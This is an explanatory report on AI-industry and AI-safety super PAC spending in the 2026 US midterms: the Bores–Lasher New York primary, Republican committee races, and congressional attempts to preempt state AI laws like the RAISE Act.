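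Voters may also have cared less about AI than the two networks did. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who now runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that he was not convinced AI was a top priority for voters. Rogelberg also cited a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, in which AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. Public First valued Bores for his support for regulation, but this did not distinguish him much from Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Voters who did care about AI therefore had no strong reason to reject Lasher.

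The attacks could still have decided the race. Lasher led by 4,284 votes that night, so Bores would have won if about 2,150 of Lasher's voters had switched to him. Leading the Future's $8 million might well have moved that many people. But the attacks also made Bores nationally known, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) pointed out, and brought in the $15 million on his side. Nobody can say how he would have done if both networks had stayed away.

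Each additional dollar probably had less effect, as danieleth had predicted at the launch. Jobs and Democracy PAC received $2 million on June 12, only eleven days before the vote, when people in the district had been seeing advertisements about Bores for months.

Besides winning the seat, both networks wanted to impress other politicians. Kovacevich thought Public First was signaling that it would support anyone who leads on AI regulation, and the size of its spending makes that believable. But the network also wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation, and Kovacevich thought it had failed at that. A cautious legislator could conclude from the race that the network will help, or that $15 million in help may not be enough.

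In his victory speech, Lasher told the two big AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Rogelberg reported that he then pledged to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation as Bores.

### Defending Our Values PAC's races

The Republican committee spread its money much more evenly. No candidate received more than a fifth of it.

| Candidate | Race | Position | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
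| Carlos De La Cruz | House, Texas 35th | Support | $1.49 million | Won the runoff, lost in November |
| Celeste Maloy | Utah | Support | $998,739 | – |
| Rhett Marques | House, Alabama 2nd | Support | $959,908 | Won the nomination, lost in November |
| Alexandra Mealer | House, Texas 9th | Support | $904,612 | Won the nomination, lost in November |
| Scott Singer | House, Florida 25th | Support | $857,426 | Won the nomination, lost in November |
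| Kevin Hern | Oklahoma | Support | $808,341 | – |
| John Cowan | Georgia | Support | $758,576 | – |
| Dan Franzese | House, Florida 25th | Oppose | $740,265 | Lost the nomination |
| Pete Ricketts | Senate, Nebraska | Support | $262,625 | Won in November |
| Briscoe Cain | House, Texas 9th | Oppose | $98,042 | Lost the nomination |

The Public First network's Republican committee spent the most on the Republican primary in Florida's 25th District, almost $1.6 million supporting Singer and attacking Franzese. In one July filing, it split an $8,780.40 bill for mailers evenly between the two men. Presumably the mailers praised one and criticised the other. Singer won the nomination and then lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future supported.

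De La Cruz, an Air Force veteran, is the brother of Representative Monica De La Cruz. He beat state Representative John Lujan in a runoff on May 26 (Texas Tribune, 2026). In November he lost to Johnny Garcia, a sheriff's deputy who called himself an "old school" Democrat. According to Associated Press' *Democrat Johnny Garcia wins election to U.S. House* (2026), President Trump had endorsed De La Cruz, and Republicans had redrawn the district to make it easier to win.

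Much the same happened in Alabama. Defending Our Values PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) of July 24 lists $228,575 in television and digital advertising for Marques, nearly a quarter of what the PAC spent on him. Marques won the nomination in another district redrawn to favour Republicans, but the Democratic incumbent, Shomari Figures, kept the seat.

The committee's choices were probably better than the November losses suggest. It spent much of its money on nomination contests, and all five Republicans whose November results appear in the table won theirs. Both candidates it opposed lost. That is a good record for a committee trying to influence which Republicans run, although some of these candidates had other advantages. De La Cruz, for example, might well have won his runoff on Trump's endorsement alone.

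Republicans then did very badly in the election, with Democrats flipping more than 40 House seats. Gage warned that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the effect of the wave. She was writing about other groups that had targeted mostly Republicans, but the same caution applies to this pair. Jobs and Democracy PAC's November victories came in a year when Democrats were winning almost everywhere, while Defending Our Values PAC was supporting Republicans. The difference between their results is therefore very weak evidence of which committee spent its money better.

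Ricketts won an unexpectedly hard race against the independent Dan Osborn. The committee deserves little credit for the win because it had spent its $262,625 on his primary. White found that the crypto industry's Fairshake network spent $13.5 million against Osborn in the general election.

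## The contest with Leading the Future over state AI laws

The two networks disagree most directly about whether Congress should preempt state AI laws and what it should put in their place. New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores sponsored, is one of those laws. From January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is similar but gives developers 15 days to report.

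Voters can learn little about what would happen to the RAISE Act from a candidate's support for "a national framework" on AI, because politicians could use that phrase for very different policies. Congress could bar states from enforcing laws like the RAISE Act, and a company whose model caused a serious incident would no longer have to report it to New York or anyone else. Congress could instead require every large developer to report incidents to a federal agency within 15 days and bar states from asking for more. New York would lose its shorter deadline, but people in states with no such law would gain one. Congress could also make the 15-day deadline a national minimum standard and let New York keep its 72-hour deadline.

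### What each side wants

Leading the Future's case starts from the fact that an AI company usually releases one model for the whole country. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*. If even a few dozen became law with different definitions and deadlines, companies would probably follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere, and that state would in effect govern people who never elected its legislators. Leading the Future also believes, in Gage's summary, that regulation entrenches big companies and helps China. Large companies can hire lawyers to handle fifty sets of rules but start-ups cannot, and Chinese developers can catch up while companies spend time on compliance.

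The argument about start-ups is weak against the RAISE Act, which exempts any company with less than $500 million in revenue, but much stronger against the many other state bills.

Public First believes, again in Gage's summary, that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that the leading developers need binding rules now. Public First Action has fought preemption without federal safeguards. Congress has not passed a general safety law for the most powerful models, so such preemption would remove the only rules of that kind in the country. It would also give companies less reason to accept a federal law, since they may agree to federal rules in exchange for relief from conflicting state laws but can wait if there are no state laws to escape.

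Carson accepts preemption of state AI laws as part of a comprehensive federal approach. Leading the Future came to support the final version of the RAISE Act, after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that weakened it. The legislature's version had allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The two sides therefore disagree about how strict a federal law must be before it overrides state laws, and the word "comprehensive" is vague enough that Carson could accept or refuse almost any bill.

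### Attempts at preemption since 2025

| Date | Attempt | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, in the House budget bill | Dead; the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1, 2025 |
| November 2025 | Republican effort to put similar language in the annual defence bill | Dead; negotiators left it out in December 2025 |
| December 11, 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Has repealed no state law |
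| March 2026 | White House policy framework | Not enacted |
| June 4, 2026 | House draft with a three-year freeze on state laws | Not enacted |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Not enacted; lapses when this Congress ends in January 2027 |

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported the second attempt on November 19, 2025, six days before Carson and Stewart announced their network. After it failed, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal funding. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* pointed out that the order defied voters in Republican and Democratic states alike, "from California to South Dakota".

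An executive order cannot override state laws the way an act of Congress can. The privacy group EPIC has contested each federal move since the order and argues that no president or agency can erase a state's AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht compared the order to a cheque that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote and that supporters of faster AI development then had to cash. The White House framework of March 2026 also focused on preemption, but it needed Congress to act.

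The most serious attempt in Congress to override state AI laws was bipartisan. On June 4 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, and in return OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) described the freeze as covering laws on AI development, so it would probably have applied to the RAISE Act.

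The draft offered federal rules in exchange for preempting state ones, but it failed to win the support it needed. Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call, in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* explains why such deals are hard to reach. Everyone accepts some exceptions to preemption, such as child safety laws, but Democrats want more of them, and each addition is likely to lose Republican votes.

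Obernolte and Trahan followed the draft with the FRONTIER Act. In *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, Restrepo (2026) wrote that it could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing the most powerful models. *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that by late September the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs.

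### Spending compared

The fairest comparison counts only independent expenditures and uses figures for both networks from the same source and date. Citation Needed's tracker provides these figures for July 2026, shortly after the New York primary. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the rows add up to slightly less than the totals.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting Democrats | 7.2 | 15.6 |
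| Opposing Democrats | 8.0 | 0 |
| Supporting Republicans | 9.3 | 4.7 |
| Opposing Republicans | 0 | 0.1 |
| Total | 24.7 | 20.8 |

Gage, using Transformer's figures, reported that the industry's side had spent $27.9 million by November 6. Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC had together spent $26.4 million by December 1. Gage's total for the other side, $44.4 million, is much higher because it includes groups outside Public First, so it cannot be used to compare the two networks.

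Leading the Future may have spent much more than $27.9 million. Stan, citing WIRED, put its general election spending at about $10 million. Adding that to the July total gives almost $35 million. Part of the gap comes from South Carolina, where Gage found $3.2 million in FEC records but $4.8 million in press reports.

The totals also make the networks look more evenly matched than they were in most of the country. Excluding the fight over Bores, the pair spent $11.3 million. Leading the Future spent nearly $20 million even by the lower count, and still had more than $20 million after the election.

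### Leading the Future's general election

Leading the Future's biggest general election bet was on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for a Senate seat in South Carolina. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline", Stan reported. The network also supported Aaron Flint in Montana's 1st District, where its Republican arm spent $590,428, and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina's 1st. Both lost. Gage counts these three as the network's competitive races, while Hashim (2026) counts only South Carolina in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, a Transformer article from the day after the election.

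Fairshake, the crypto network that Leading the Future copied, won mainly in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how Fairshake spreads fairly small sums among candidates who are going to win anyway, which rewards friendly politicians and improves its win rate. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Spending in safe seats may well buy goodwill, but it does not show legislators that the donor can beat them.

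Leading the Future did have one win at its rival's expense, when Jared Moskowitz beat Scott Singer in Florida.

### Whether the pair countered preemption

Congress has not passed preemption, but the pair cannot take credit for its early defeats. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against it before either network existed. Negotiators dropped the language from the defence bill within weeks of Public First's launch, when its two committees had not yet supported a candidate. The June draft is a better test of their influence, since they were spending heavily by then. But labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it too, and there is no good evidence that House Democrats rejected it with Public First's money in mind.

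The simplest way for the pair to stop preemption would be to elect people who vote against it. The newly elected members don't take office until January 2027, so they have not yet cast any votes in Congress. The number the pair helped elect also matters less than it might have in a closer year. Democrats could end up with as many as 261 House seats, according to Hashim, 43 more than a majority, and the pair had spent on only a handful of those races. The Republican committee might have mattered more, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Democrats were heading for about 56, but most of its general election candidates lost. Pete Ricketts won, but his position on chip exports does not show how he would vote on preempting state AI laws.

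It is also unclear how many of these politicians are allies against Leading the Future. Both networks spent money supporting Kevin Hern, an Oklahoma Republican. Leading the Future endorsed Josh Gottheimer, the New Jersey Democrat whom Public First Action praised in its advertisements. Politicians can evidently accept help from both networks, so neither network can be very sure of their support.

The case that the spending deters state legislators is stronger. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, described the industry's money as meant to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push for them. The attacks on Bores fit that description, particularly because Leading the Future continued them after it came to support the final version of his law. A state legislator thinking of sponsoring the next RAISE Act would look at what happened to him. Public First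 defended him, but he lost anyway, so its support is only partly reassuring.

The legislator would have less reason to worry after November, when Leading the Future lost its competitive races. Hashim expected members of Congress to fear the industry's super PACs less, and White made the similar point that crypto's influence in Congress depends largely on lawmakers' fear of its dominance. Stan reported that even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Public First's two committees did not spend in South Carolina, Montana or North Carolina, so if legislators are less afraid, it is mostly because of how people voted there.

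The two PACs were also limited to congressional races, although the laws in dispute come from the states. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that other super PACs on both sides of the AI debate were spending in state elections by August.

The pair could also have helped by making voters care more about AI. Voters' concern certainly rose, whether or not the pair caused it. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That is hard to reconcile with AI's low rank in the Blue Rose survey, but the exit poll also asked about data centres, so a voter worried about electricity bills could have agreed without having any opinion on incident reports.

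Data centres probably did much more than super PACs to make AI an election issue. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Public First is mainly concerned about dangerous models, and its committees spent money on 16 candidates. The public was also already unhappy with AI. The Council on Foreign Relations cites polling in which 26 percent of voters felt positive about it and 46 percent felt negative.

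Super PAC advertisements were poorly suited to changing this because so many avoid the subject. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. In one, Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised Ben McAdams of Utah for having "fought back against MAGA". The New York primary was different because the fight between the networks itself became news, which is probably the pair's best claim to have drawn attention to the issue.

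### Rival accounts of the result

Stan reported that Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and Carson said, "We showed our might." Leading the Future replied that it was committed to several election cycles and that "2028 will show who actually cares". It has more than $20 million left and can afford to stay active until then, though a network would also say this after poor election results.

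Stan, citing Fortune, noted that most Republicans supported by either side lost, and the national Democratic wave explains both sets of losses without reference to AI. The wave also reached South Carolina, one of several states that Hashim listed as long considered unwinnable for Democrats. Public First reads Flint's and Buckhout's defeats as evidence that voters rejected the industry's position on regulation. By that reasoning, the defeats of four Republicans whom the two PACs supported would mean that voters rejected AI safeguards, which hardly anyone believes.

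Some analysts think AI contributed to the Democratic wave. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, wrote that anger over data centres helped Democrats, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed their victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim was more cautious and thought AI had not decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, acknowledged that AI had probably touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and corruption. Even the strongest of these accounts credits public sentiment, which Public First shared but did not create.

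Hashim also wrote that "safety PACs won big", which overstates Public First's success. The description fits two other groups much better, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, which attacked candidates they considered too close to the AI industry. All 11 of their targets lost, according to Gage, though most were Republicans.

The election may still end the campaign for the kind of preemption Leading the Future wanted. Hashim expected the new Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act in the first months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption. That would be close to the bargain Carson says he would accept. However, Hashim made this forecast the morning after the vote, and Trump would have to sign the bill. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a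 Sensible Approach*, saw the threat of a veto as a reason for Congress to settle for lighter rules.

Irwin and colleagues warned that Democrats may not agree among themselves either, because so many different kinds of Democrat won. Some Republicans want to reclaim the issue. Spicer (2026), in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, urged the party to legislate on AI safety before 2028. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argued that her party could not wait until 2028 to deliver safeguards. She had spent the summer promoting a deal that included preemption, so state laws will probably be up for negotiation again in 2027.
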